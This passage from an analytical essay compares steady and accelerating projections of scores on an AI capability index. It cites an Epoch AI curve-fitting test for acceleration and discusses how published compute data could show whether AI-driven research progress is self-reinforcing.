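Later AECI scores should gradually show whether the pace of progress doubled once or keeps rising. Both cases in the table start at 29 points a year. The pace then stays constant in the first case and rises 1.9-fold every year in the second.

| Time from now | Points gained at a steady pace | Points gained at a rising pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
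| 3 months | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 14.5 | 17.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 29 | 41 | 12 |
| 2 years | 58 | 118 | 60 |

After six months, the two cases differ by less than half of the Mythos jump, so one unusually strong or weak model could make them hard to tell apart. After a year, they differ by twice that jump. If dprkay's reading is right and the pace then stays steady, the gain over the year should be below 29 points, because the jump won't recur. Anthropic would also need harder benchmarks by then, or scores will level off near the top of the scale regardless of what the models can do.

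Epoch AI used a more formal version of this test in April 2026. It fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper until it reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures of capability, including the ECI and the length of tasks that models can complete, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models seem to have driven it. Repeating the test on scores from after the change to reasoning models would show whether progress is still accelerating.

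Even a pace that keeps rising wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic may also be adding research chips at a rising rate. The strongest evidence would be a pace that kept rising while experiment compute and staff grew no faster than before. If the pace rose and fell with experiment compute, Tadepalli's account would be more plausible. A steady pace would be harder to interpret. Cotra reasons that new ideas get harder to find, so AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. The feedback could therefore be getting stronger even if the pace stayed the same. If Anthropic published the growth of its experiment compute alongside the AECI scores, outsiders could distinguish between these cases without learning how any of its models work.
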